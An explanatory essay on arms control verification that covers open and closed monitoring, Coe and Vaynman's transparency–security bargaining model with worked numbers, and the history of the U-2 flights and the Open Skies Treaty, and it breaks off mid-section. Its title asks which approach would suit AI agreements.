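# Open and closed monitoring in arms control: inspections, satellites and overflights, and which would suit AI

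## What open and closed monitoring are

Open and closed monitoring are two ways for a state to check whether another state is keeping an arms control agreement. Closed monitoring needs no help from the watched state. Satellites photograph its bases, antennas abroad pick up its radio signals, and spies report on its factories. Open monitoring requires the watched state to let inspectors in, hand over data about its weapons or allow foreign aircraft to fly over its territory. The terms come from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2019 paper by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, which uses them in a bargaining model meant to explain why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

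An arms control agreement limits the number, size, location, testing or production of weapons, or the size of armed forces. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s capped the tonnage and gun calibre of large warships. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Such agreements can save a lot of money. Coe and Vaynman put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of global output. But a state that complies while its rival cheats ends up weaker than if it had never signed, so each side wants a way to check that the other is complying.

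### Monitoring, verification and their errors

Monitoring is collecting information on what a state is doing. Verification is judging, from that information and any other evidence, whether the state is keeping the agreement. Ifft points out in *Witness for the Prosecution* that people often use "verification" for both. Satellite operators and inspectors do the monitoring, but political leaders do the verification. Inspection teams under the American–Soviet treaties could therefore report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation".

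Several steps lie between the two. *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists them in order: technicians process the raw data, analysts interpret them, and specialists try to identify the event, usually with help from other sources. Officials then weigh how much it matters. The result is often a probability. For example, SALT II, the 1979 successor to SALT I, forbade changing an existing missile's throw-weight (the payload it can lift) by more than 5%. SIPRI suggests that the available instruments might detect a change of that size with only about 50% confidence, which is a poor basis for an accusation.

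Monitoring can make two kinds of error: a missed violation, when it fails to detect cheating, and a false alarm, when an innocent event looks like cheating. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Suppose a state uses seismographs to listen for secret nuclear tests. If it investigates only large tremors, it may miss small tests, but if it investigates every small tremor too, it will catch those tests and also have to investigate many earthquakes.

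There have been both missed violations and false alarms. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world, was inspecting its plants. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) recounts that the programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Ifft recalls Cold War enthusiasts who mistook earthquakes for nuclear tests and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites.

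The difference between declared and undeclared sites was central to Iraq's case, and it comes up in almost every agreement with inspections. Declared sites are those a state has reported under the agreement. Inspectors can be very good at checking them and still miss a whole programme somewhere else.

### Which tools need consent

Closed monitoring, unlike open monitoring, does not require the watched state to cooperate. "Closed" means that the state stays closed to outsiders, not that the treaty is secret. The United States and the Soviet Union published SALT I, for example, and each then checked the other's compliance from a distance.

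The main tools sort as follows.

| Tool | How it works | Must the watched state agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance satellites | Photograph sites from orbit or map them by radar | No |
| Signal interception | Antennas outside the country record radio traffic and the data that missiles broadcast in test flights | No |
| Seismic stations abroad | Record the ground waves from underground explosions | No |
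| Human sources | Spies, defectors and informants pass on what they know | No |
| Data exchange | The state reports how many weapons it has, of what types and where, and updates the list | Yes |
| Routine inspection | Inspectors visit declared sites regularly and compare what they find with the reports | Yes |
| Short-notice inspection | Inspectors pick a declared site and arrive before the host has time to rearrange it | Yes |
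| Challenge inspection | Inspectors go to a place, often an undeclared one, where another party suspects a violation | Yes |
| Permanent monitoring | Inspectors or instruments stay at a site, such as a factory gate, and check what leaves | Yes |
| Agreed overflight | Aircraft carrying agreed sensors fly over the territory | Yes |

An on-site inspection is a visit by inspectors from the other party or an international body to a place where limited or banned activity could occur. Between visits, seals and cameras can record whether anyone has moved or opened something.

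Open monitoring adds to closed monitoring rather than replacing it, and states that gain the right to inspect keep using their satellites. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* treats inspections under START, the 1991 American–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear forces, as a way to confirm what satellites and data exchanges had already indicated, not as a separate source. International inspectors also use closed monitoring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) describes how national intelligence agencies voluntarily give the IAEA tips about where undeclared nuclear sites might be.

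The two also differ in how long they last. States run satellites and listening posts for general intelligence, with or without a treaty, but inspections last only as long as the agreement that provides for them. When New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, so did the right to inspect.

Treaties use the term national technical means (NTM), which is narrower than closed monitoring. It covers a state's own satellites, radars, seismic stations and signal interception when the state uses them to check compliance, but not spies. Treaties protect only methods that fit "generally recognized principles of international law", so a state that must leave the other side's satellites alone may still arrest its agents. Negotiators left the boundary of NTM vague. According to the usual American explanation, which SIPRI reports, Moscow would not openly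 accept US intelligence posts in third countries as legitimate, and Washington would not accept a definition that excluded them.

### Cases near the line

The same instrument can be used for open or closed monitoring. An aircraft with a camera is closed monitoring when it crosses a border without permission, as the American U-2 spy plane did over the Soviet Union, and open monitoring when a treaty permits the flight. Satellites don't need permission because a state's sovereignty covers its airspace but not the orbits above it. A seismograph in a neighbouring country doesn't need the monitored state's permission either, but one in a sealed box on that state's own soil does.

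Other arrangements lie between the two kinds. A non-interference clause is a treaty promise not to obstruct the other side's NTM, often joined to a ban on deliberate concealment. Cooperative measures go further. The watched state makes its forces easier to observe from a distance, without letting foreigners into the country. It might park bombers in the open for a time, build two kinds of aircraft with visibly different features, or leave the data from missile tests unencrypted.

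Strictly, Coe and Vaynman's definition would count much of this as open monitoring, since they list acting "without concealment" among the ways a state can open up. Yet they class SALT I, which had a non-interference clause, as a closed deal. The sensible reading is that a promise to leave satellites alone protects closed monitoring without making it open, and that an agreement becomes open when the watched state gives access or information that the other side could not have gathered itself. Displays of bombers remain a borderline case. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes building on this middle ground through "cooperative technical means", in which remote sensing with the watched state's help does work that used to need visiting inspectors.

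Consent separates open from closed monitoring better than intrusiveness does, though intrusiveness is the more familiar test. Diplomats have long called inspections intrusive and satellites non-intrusive. SIPRI finds this odd, and compares the watched state to a householder. Someone could photograph the house from the air, tap the telephone, question departing guests and go through the bank records, and in the usual language of arms control none of this would be intrusive, because nobody had stepped onto the property. Closed monitoring is done without asking the watched state, but it can reveal a great deal.

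SIPRI also points out that a state can interfere with any monitoring technique it rejects, including satellites, if it is willing to bear the costs and risks. This is a reason not to draw too sharp a line between open and closed monitoring, since closed monitoring still depends to some degree on the monitored state tolerating it, even though it doesn't need that state's permission.

### What a satellite can count

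Closed monitoring relies mainly on satellites, and the usefulness of their images depends partly on resolution and revisit time. Resolution is the size of the smallest detail that an image captures. At about 30 centimetres, which the best commercial satellites now offer, an analyst can tell a lorry from a car but cannot read a number plate. Revisit time is the time between passes over the same place, and it depends on the orbit and on how many satellites a state has. Anyone who can predict the passes can move things between them. Ordinary cameras also need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud, but their images take more skill to interpret. Neither kind of satellite can see through a roof, and camouflage can fool both.

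These limits made US estimates of Soviet missile production uncertain before START. The United States watched the factories from outside, but coverage was not continuous and analysts struggled to tell vehicles carrying missiles from other traffic, according to the Congressional Research Service. However, a satellite can search an entire country, while an inspector sees one site at a time. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) therefore present remote monitoring as a complement to inspections, including for finding undeclared mines, production plants and storage sites.

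Missile silos and warheads illustrate the contrast. A silo is a concrete shaft in the ground with a heavy lid. Building one requires months of digging, roads and construction traffic, and the finished silo can't be moved. A state can therefore count its rival's silos by satellite with little risk of a large mistake.

Satellite photographs cannot show how many warheads a long-range missile carries. It may carry one or several, each inside a reentry vehicle, the shell that protects it on its way back through the atmosphere, and the missile's nose cone covers them all. Closed monitoring can still give a rough ceiling, because tracking a missile's test flights reveals how many reentry vehicles that type can release. START took a similar approach and counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same set number of warheads, regardless of how many were on board. Finding the actual number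 on a particular missile requires an on-site inspection. Under New START, each side declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the other side's inspectors could check, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) describes.

### Why states refuse access

Closer access gives better evidence of compliance, but it may also reveal secrets useful to an adversary. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and it is why states do not simply agree to inspections everywhere. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learn how the base is laid out and guarded, which would help anyone planning to attack it. Even a written list has this drawback. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that detailed, current data on where weapons are can be used to target them as well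 as to count them.

Negotiators have reduced the problem through managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The host may, for instance, cover equipment or restrict which instruments inspectors bring. In the warhead example, inspectors need to know only the number of reentry vehicles, so the host can cover the vehicles and let inspectors count the shapes.

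An information barrier is a device or procedure that gives inspectors the answer they need but withholds the underlying measurement. For example, under a treaty that limited warheads themselves, inspectors might want to confirm that an object was a real warhead. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its full readings might reveal the weapon's design. The barrier would compare the readings with those from a reference warhead and display only "match" or "no match". Inspectors would need assurance that nobody had rigged the device, and the hosts would need assurance that it did not leak the readings. Researchers have worked on such systems for decades and some are fairly mature, but according to Mayhew and colleagues, no treaty has yet used one to identify warheads.

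### How good monitoring has to be

Governments do not insist on perfect monitoring, which no agreement provides. They usually ask whether they could detect a significant violation in time to respond. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant cheating early enough to offset it. The Reagan administration thought this standard too lax. It believed the Soviet Union would break rules even when doing so brought no military advantage, and that tolerating this would be politically damaging, so it asked for "effective verification", which would also catch lesser violations.

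The standards differed less in practice than in speeches. When Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser to Reagan, defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate, he claimed "not perfect confidence, but high confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for long without some sign of it. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) quotes this as an example of the ordinary test, and it is hard to see what the stricter label added.

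How good monitoring must be depends on what an agreement limits and how many it allows. Battleships took years to build, so even slow and patchy spying would find an illegal one well before it put to sea. A few hidden warheads change little if each side may keep thousands, but one or two could be decisive if the agreement allows none, so a ban needs much better monitoring than a high limit does.

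The test also assumes that a state that detects cheating will respond to it. Many American critics in the 1970s and 1980s argued that the United States lacked either the forces or the will to respond to Soviet violations, and that closer monitoring therefore could not make the treaties worth having.

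## A bargaining model of when each kind of monitoring works

Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for the rarity of arms control, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete. A state that wants to prove it is complying can let the other side's inspectors in, so if it refuses, openness must harm it in some way. Their model weighs that harm against the value of detecting cheating. It shows when closed monitoring is enough for a deal, when a deal is possible only with inspections, and when no deal is possible.

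### The players and their choices

Two states, A (the monitor) and B (the watched state), dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence. The disputed thing is worth 1 in each period, and each state wants as much of it as possible. A first chooses whether to take a costly action against B or peacefully offer a division. The costly action may be an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up to match B's. Coe and Vaynman treat these alike because they are all expensive and aim to preserve A's power relative to B's. "Conflict" below means any of these actions.

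If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If B refuses, conflict follows and the game ends. If B accepts, it can then invest in arms without telling A. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. B reveals a success at once, because showing its new weapons gives it bargaining power. If the investment fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ_c when B is closed and τ_o when B is open, with τ_o at least as high as τ_c. Then the next period begins.

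Each state also expects some value, W, from conflict. The model represents the transparency–security trade-off by letting openness raise A's W and lower B's, because A may learn things that would help it in a conflict.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values next period's gains relative to this period's | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds | 0.1 |
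| k | Cost of that investment | 0.5 |
| τ_c | Chance that A detects a failed attempt when B is closed | 0.1 |
| τ_o | The same chance when B is open | Varies |
| W_c^A and W_c^B | Value of conflict to A and to B while B is closed | 12 and 6 |
| W_o^A and W_o^B | Value of conflict to A and to B while B is open | Depends on τ_o |
| W_n^B | Value of conflict to B once it is newly armed | 18 |

The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Coe and Vaynman or any real dispute. With δ at 0.95, receiving 1 in every period forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. Conflict leaves the two states with 12 and 6, a total of 18, so it destroys 2, which they could save by agreeing.

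Without a deal, B stays closed and arms when it gets the chance. A either tolerates this or chooses conflict. In the example, A chooses conflict because successful arming would raise B's conflict value from 6 to 18, with most of the gain taken from A.

In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed here to avoid giving A an advantage in the conflict, not to hide its arming, which A already expects. A state that was not arming would have the same reason to keep inspectors out, so a refusal is weak evidence of a secret programme.

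### When closed monitoring is enough

In a closed deal, B stays closed and does not arm, and A rewards it with a better division than B could get by fighting. If A detects cheating, the reward stops and both states go back to what they would have done without a deal. Such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_p^B).

V_p^B is what B gets after the deal collapses, and the surplus S is the total value of 20 minus what both states would get after a collapse. The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the discounted gain from successful arming multiplied by the probability of success, minus the cost of trying. The left side is the reward B risks by cheating, multiplied by the probability of losing it. B loses the reward if the arming succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if the arming fails and A detects the attempt.

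In the example a collapse means conflict, so V_p^B is 6 and S is 2. A will not accept less than the 12 it could get from conflict, which means it can promise B at most 8. Suppose B cheats for one period:

- It pays 0.5.
- It has a 10% chance of raising its value from 8 to 18, an expected gain of 1.
- It has a 90% chance of failing. If A then detects the attempt, which happens with probability 0.1, B drops from 8 to 6. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2, or 0.18.

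The net gain of 0.82 comes a period later, so it is worth 0.78 today. That is more than the 0.5 B gives up to get it, so B cheats. Cheating remains worthwhile until A's chance of detecting a failed attempt reaches about 0.26.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their first corollary is that the two states will make a closed deal if A's own monitoring meets the requirement, and not otherwise. The requirement is higher when B can arm quickly or when the new weapon would greatly change the balance of power. For example, a state with advanced nuclear skills needs closer watching than a beginner, because its secret bomb programme would be more likely to succeed before anyone noticed. The requirement is also harder to meet when the weapon is difficult to see. Warships are large and look unlike merchant ships, so a closed deal should be easier to reach on warships than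 on cyber weapons of similar military importance.

Coe and Vaynman use this corollary to explain the interwar naval treaties, which relied on spies and newspapers. They also use it to explain why an American proposal to freeze missile forces failed in 1964 but a similar agreement, SALT I, succeeded after satellites had raised τ_c.

### The floor and the ceiling on openness

When closed monitoring falls short, B can improve A's chances of detection by opening up. An open deal has to meet two conditions. One deals with secret cheating, and it looks like the condition for a closed deal with τ_o in place of τ_c:

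δ[λ + τ_o(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_n^B − V_p^B).

V_p^B may now be lower, because A can punish B while B is still open and A's prospects in a conflict are better.

The other condition deals with breaking the agreement openly:

1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The 1 is the value of the current period, which the states have already divided. The term δW_o^A is what A could get by turning on B in the next period and using what the inspectors have learned. The remaining terms on the left are what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. B pays k, then receives W_n^B if the arming succeeds or V_c^B, its value without a deal, if it fails. A deal must offer each state at least as much as it could get by abandoning it, and the two amounts cannot add up to more than there is to share.

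The condition on secret cheating sets a minimum level of openness, which is again the transparency requirement. The condition on open breach sets a maximum, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. The more A learns, the more it could gain from conflict, and past the maximum, no division that B would accept could persuade A to keep the peace.

If inspections gave away nothing of military use, there would be a floor but no ceiling. The second corollary is that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Suppose B could build a decisive weapon quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of any cheating at once, and events would then unfold as they would have without a deal. A therefore loses nothing by signing, and both states save the costs of arming and conflict for as long as the deal lasts. Monitoring need not be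 perfect, because B also gains from the deal and would lose by ending it.

The third corollary covers the usual case, in which closed monitoring is too weak and inspections reveal sensitive information. An open deal then occurs if and only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling.

In the example, B could secure a value of about 6.67 by expelling the inspectors and arming, which leaves 13.33 for A. A's conflict value starts at 12, so openness can add at most 1.33 before A would rather fight. How much detection that allows depends on how much the inspectors reveal. If openness moves conflict value from B to A at a rate of 3 per unit of detection probability, raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.2 shifts 0.3, and the ceiling on detection probability is about 0.54. At a rate of 12, the ceiling is about 0.21, which is below any workable floor.

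| Conflict value moved to A per unit of openness | Lowest workable detection probability | Highest secure detection probability | Is an open deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | No limit | Yes |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.54 | Yes |
| 12 | 0.59 | 0.21 | No |

The floor rises with the leakage because a stronger A insists on a larger share of the total, which leaves B with less to lose by cheating. With these numbers, no open deal is possible once the rate passes about 5.6.

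Demanding more access can therefore prevent a workable agreement. At a rate of 3, inspections that detect 40% of failed attempts would support a deal, but inspections that detect 90% would not, because B could no longer count on A to keep the peace. In Coe and Vaynman's reading, this is why talks on the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, failed over inspections almost anywhere but succeeded over narrower ones.

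The basic model has one state that arms and another that watches. The appendix extends it to two states that each do both. An open deal is then possible if the trade-off is mild for both sides, but not if it is too severe for either one, even if the other would willingly admit inspectors.

### What makes the trade-off mild or severe

How much security an inspected state loses for each gain in detection depends partly on the weapon. Inspectors need to see more places, more often and more closely if the banned item is small, is quick to make or deploy, could be at many sites, or resembles something civilian.

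Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. The first would prohibit producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb's core. Checking it would mean inspecting reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which are usually large and few and work slowly. The second would allow production of the material but prohibit turning it into weapons. That work is small in scale and quick, and a state can pass it off as testing conventional explosives. Checking this ban could mean inspecting many military bases, where inspectors would see much that is unrelated to the ban.

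The same treaty could also be much riskier for one government than for another, because inspectors learn more of value where a government keeps other secrets at the inspected sites. If civilian companies own the sites and a free press already reports on the country's affairs, a visit reveals little that outsiders didn't know. If the army owns the sites and the government controls the press, the same visit might reveal the quality of other weapons, the state of the economy or discontent among officers.

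American officials were thinking in these terms by 1951. That year the CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* considered a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to count and check each other's forces in stages. It argued that more frequent and thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets.

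The analysts then tried to work out which side would gain more. The Soviet Union already knew far more about the United States than the United States knew about it, so Washington could expect to gain more in the early stages. Later stages would be riskier, as Soviet inspectors got closer to American technology. In the passages that Coe and Vaynman reproduce, the analysts expected detailed inspection of atomic research to help Moscow a great deal. They were also convinced that the Soviet Union would sign in bad faith. The estimate is therefore good evidence that officials saw both halves of the trade-off, but not that the trade-off alone prevented an agreement.

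### Giving inspectors less to pass on

The CIA analysts suggested that inspectors check numbers, types and sizes but stay away from technical specifications and performance data. Inspections should exclude research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons altogether. Both countries should take each step at the same time, starting with the least sensitive information. The analysts accepted that these limits would reduce what the United States learned, and doubted that anyone could stop information from leaking ahead of schedule.

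A 1959 Soviet proposal at the United Nations also used stages, and tied the amount of inspection to the amount of disarmament. The Soviet Union gave a similar reason, that foreign inspectors might learn things that endangered a state while it still had forces to protect.

Cryptography could make disclosure in stages more credible. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose that a state commit at the outset to a complete list of its sites and weapons, but reveal the sensitive entries only in sequence. Inspectors would check each entry as it was revealed. The state could not rewrite the list to suit what the other side had discovered, and the other side would not get a full set of targets on the first day. However, the method only controls when the list is revealed, so inspectors could still notice other things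 during a visit.

A trusted third party could address that problem. B would give an outside body all the access it needed, and the body would tell A only whether B was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, because A gets its assurance without learning B's secrets. Even an imperfect monitor could be enough. In the example where openness moved 12 units of conflict value to A, a monitor that held back a little more than half of the useful information would bring the rate below 5.6 and make a deal possible.

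The difficulty is finding a body that both states trust. A must believe that the body would report a violation, even by a powerful or friendly government. B must believe that it can keep a secret, as Egel and Vaynman (2021) stress in discussing the IAEA in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. The CIA, for instance, reportedly infiltrated the United Nations teams inspecting Iraq in the 1990s. The secrets may also be industrial. Baker cites an IAEA historian on governments' lasting fear that inspectors might steal such secrets, and notes that Japan pushed for especially strict rules on what the agency's inspectors could disclose. Using a third party helps only if the states trust it to resist infiltration and pressure more than they trust each other.

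### Objections to the model

Coe and Vaynman assume that A sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm. They say in a footnote that a modest rate of false alarms would make deals harder to sustain without changing the main results. What counts as modest depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose that in the example A wrongly concludes in 5% of periods that a compliant B has tried to arm, and that every alarm ends the deal for good. The surplus from a deal then falls from 2 to about 1, and the detection probability needed for a closed deal rises from 0.26 to about 0.67. If the false-alarm rate exceeds about 9%, even certain detection isn't enough.

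Real agreements break down less easily than those in the model because states can ask questions before they retaliate. Egel and Vaynman note that American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties since 1972 have included joint commissions to sort out irregularities in compliance. Inspectors can also clear a state of suspicion by visiting the suspected site. The model leaves out this benefit of open monitoring, which counts in favour of inspections.

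The model also leaves out the cost of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection budgets are tiny compared with the costs of arming and war, and that although a very high cost could in theory prevent a deal, they suspect this is rare. This is convincing for budgets, but inspections can also disrupt military operations. Baker quotes the American chief negotiator of New START, who recalled the military services complaining about the expense of eliminating weapons and about inspections interrupting operations. These complaints helped to produce a more streamlined inspection regime. The model doesn't account for such interruptions, since they are neither inspection spending nor leaks of secrets. In her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman does include material costs alongside security risks, and says that these costs are considerably higher for frequent inspections than for written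 reports. Gan's model of AI agreements, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), does the opposite of Coe and Vaynman's, including the cost of monitoring but leaving out its security risk.

A harder objection comes from domestic politics, which earlier scholars, including Nancy Gallagher, saw as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that it is such an obstacle only because the trade-off is severe. Hawks want more monitoring than the other side can safely accept. If access revealed nothing useful to a rival, governments could adopt whatever level of monitoring satisfied their most sceptical faction.

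This works well for sceptics whom better evidence would persuade, but less well when leaders object to inspectors for political reasons. An American government paper from 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite, put military vulnerability first among Soviet worries about inspections, but also described a "fundamental objection" to any authority on Soviet soil that the leadership did not control. Egel and Vaynman add that Soviet leaders feared openness would make their own citizens doubt the system. The model can include some of these concerns because it counts attempts to overthrow a regime as conflict, but losing authority at home may hurt a government even if no foreign rival exploits the loss.

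In her book, Vaynman argues that upheaval inside a rival state can help arms control by making that state's intentions less certain. A state that is 90% sure its enemy would cheat sees no point in a deal. If a new leader or public unrest lowers that to 50%, an agreement with strong monitoring may be worth the risk. States that already cooperate informally may instead respond to upheaval by signing a formal agreement with light reporting, in case relations worsen. The 2020 model doesn't capture these effects because it assumes both players know each other's incentives from the start. It also assumes they know how much openness would hurt B, which governments often don't. Coe and Vaynman find that Washington largely failed to see how dangerous inspections were for Saddam Hussein's regime, and took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

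Other writers emphasise obstacles other than monitoring. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because Russia and China want to overturn the order that the United States wants to preserve. Coe and Vaynman's model already assumes opposed aims, since whatever one state gains in the division, the other loses. A deal can still benefit both states because arming is expensive. According to Coe and Vaynman, Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, emphasises that Washington favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which Moscow was ahead. They respond that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. That is a fair explanation of why states bargain at all, but it does not show that monitoring, rather than the terms on offer, usually prevents a deal.

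The evidence for the theory comes from cases that its authors chose: Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and some of the superpowers' Cold War negotiations. They say they wanted variety in period, weapons and type of state, and they calculate that these arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows that the cases were important, but it is little guide to how often the trade-off decides the outcome elsewhere. The paired Cold War cases are stronger evidence because each compares a failed negotiation with a later success over similar weapons. Vaynman has since assembled a much larger set of about 225 agreements since 1713, but her statistical chapter tests the effect of political volatility, not the trade-off.

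The trade-off is also hard to measure, and studying more cases would not solve this. Coe and Vaynman judge its severity from what policymakers said and wrote at the time. Policymakers' views can shift even when the weapons do not change, as Soviet views of inspections did in the 1980s. To predict a deal rather than explain one afterwards, an analyst would need to know in advance how much access a government could tolerate, and governments have good reasons to misstate this while bargaining.

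## Overflight without consent and with it: the U-2 and Open Skies

An aircraft photographing a country collects much the same information whether or not the country consents. Consent affects how long the flights can continue, which cameras the aircraft carries and who sees the pictures. In 1955 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly freely over their territory. Moscow refused, and from 1956 American U-2 aircraft flew over the Soviet Union anyway, until a missile brought one down in 1960. In 1992 members of both former Cold War blocs signed a treaty that permitted observation flights over each other's territory under detailed rules.

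### Eisenhower's offer

At a summit in Geneva with the Soviet, British and French leaders on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and allow unlimited aerial photography of each other's territory. According to *Open Skies: The 1955 Proposal and its Current Revival*, the offer was meant to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament and, if it accepted, to learn what it was keeping secret.

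Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, responded at a buffet that evening. Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, recorded the exchange in his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Khrushchev argued that the flights would do nothing for disarmament and would only confirm the fragmentary information both intelligence services already had. Eisenhower suggested that Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, would have given a great many roubles during the war for good photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides against surprise attack.

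Both were right, and Coe and Vaynman list the Soviet refusal among their examples of the transparency–security trade-off. It is an imperfect example because Khrushchev also objected that the plan left both sides' weapons as they were. There was no limit for the flights to check, so the Soviet Union would have given up secrets without getting any restraint in return.

Washington also stood to learn more from the plan than Moscow did. In 1951, CIA analysts had expected the same of the early stages of inspection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2000), the administration of George H. W. Bush judged decades later that the plan would have "dramatically changed the quantity and quality of our knowledge" of the Soviet Union.

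In October the United States offered to include its overseas bases, according to a chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, but the Soviet Union did not accept. In November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that his government would consider aerial photography at "the concluding stage" of disarmament. Waiting until then would have made the photographs less useful to an attacker, but it would also have meant that they could not reassure anyone while the weapons still existed.

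### What the U-2 found

The U-2 was a light jet that flew at about 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters. The CIA used civilian pilots for flights over the Soviet Union because Eisenhower thought Moscow would see the use of military pilots as an act of war, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. He approved each of these flights himself and sometimes struck out part of a route.

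The US Air Force claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 of its new Bison heavy bombers. The U-2's first important result was evidence against this claim. In July 1956, U-2s made five flights over Soviet territory and photographed nine long-range bomber bases, none of which had any Bisons. Because of this, the White House turned down Air Force requests for more B-52s to catch up, according to the CIA's internal history of the U-2 (1992). Bisons could have been based elsewhere, but it would have been hard to keep a force of that size away from all nine bases. The flights therefore saved the United States from building unnecessary bombers, without any agreement between the two countries.

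The U-2 photographs did not end the public argument about bombers, because the CIA had to protect its source. When the agency began issuing new estimates of Bison production that November, it did not reveal that they were based on photographs.

The number of Soviet missiles was harder to settle. U-2s photographed the test ranges at Kapustin Yar and Tyuratam, but American officials wanted to know how many long-range missiles were ready to launch elsewhere. Khrushchev encouraged high estimates, telling journalists in November 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had deployed as many as 100 missiles, while the Army, the Navy and the CIA doubted that it had deployed any, since nobody could find one outside the test ranges. In January 1960 the director of the CIA, the defence secretary and the Air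 Force chief of staff each gave the Senate a different number.

Analysts reasoned that the first Soviet intercontinental missile was too large to be based away from a railway, so the CIA proposed to search along the tracks. A flight in February 1960 found no missile sites, but another in April photographed a new launch area at Tyuratam. The next flight, on 1 May, was meant to cover suspected sites in the north but did not reach them.

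The CIA's history suggests that the U-2's photographs supported sceptics of the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but did not settle the argument. They covered too little of the country to convince the Air Force, and officials were still arguing when the flights ended. Other accounts often credit the U-2 with disproving the gap. Orlov, a retired colonel of the Soviet air defence forces, takes a version of this view in *The U-2 Program*, writing that by early 1960 the flights had helped to establish that the Soviet Union was deploying missiles very slowly.

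### Why there were so few flights, and how they ended

The CIA made only 24 deep flights over the Soviet Union in almost four years, including the last. For most of that time Soviet forces could not reach the aircraft, and the obstacle was political. The CIA had assured Eisenhower that the Soviet Union would seldom detect the U-2, but Soviet radar picked up the first flights. Analysts later found fighters in the photographs, climbing towards the U-2 and falling away. Moscow protested on 10 July 1956, and Eisenhower halted the flights that day. He told the CIA's director that if another country did the same to the United States, "the reaction would be drastic."

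Eisenhower allowed some U-2 flights in 1957, mostly over remote areas. No flights took place for more than 16 months before one in July 1959. In April 1959 he tentatively approved several, but he withdrew his approval the next day.

By 1960 Soviet missiles could reach the U-2. On 1 May a missile exploded just behind Francis Gary Powers's aircraft near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and Powers parachuted down and was captured. The US government assumed that he was dead and put out a cover story that a weather plane had been lost. Khrushchev waited several days before revealing that the pilot was alive and had confessed. Eisenhower then took responsibility. When a summit opened in Paris on 16 May, Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower said that the flights had stopped and would not resume, but he refused to apologise, and the summit collapsed.

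Reconnaissance satellites soon took over the work from orbit, where Soviet air defences could not reach them.

### How the Open Skies Treaty worked

President Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in May 1989, partly to test how far the Soviet Union's new openness went. Negotiations between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began in February 1990. The Soviet Union wanted to exclude large areas on national security grounds. In November 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow, it agreed to open its whole territory if the flights used Soviet aircraft and sensors, so that nobody could bring a hidden instrument. The other states preferred to use their own aircraft but accepted a compromise that let the country being overflown supply the plane if it chose.

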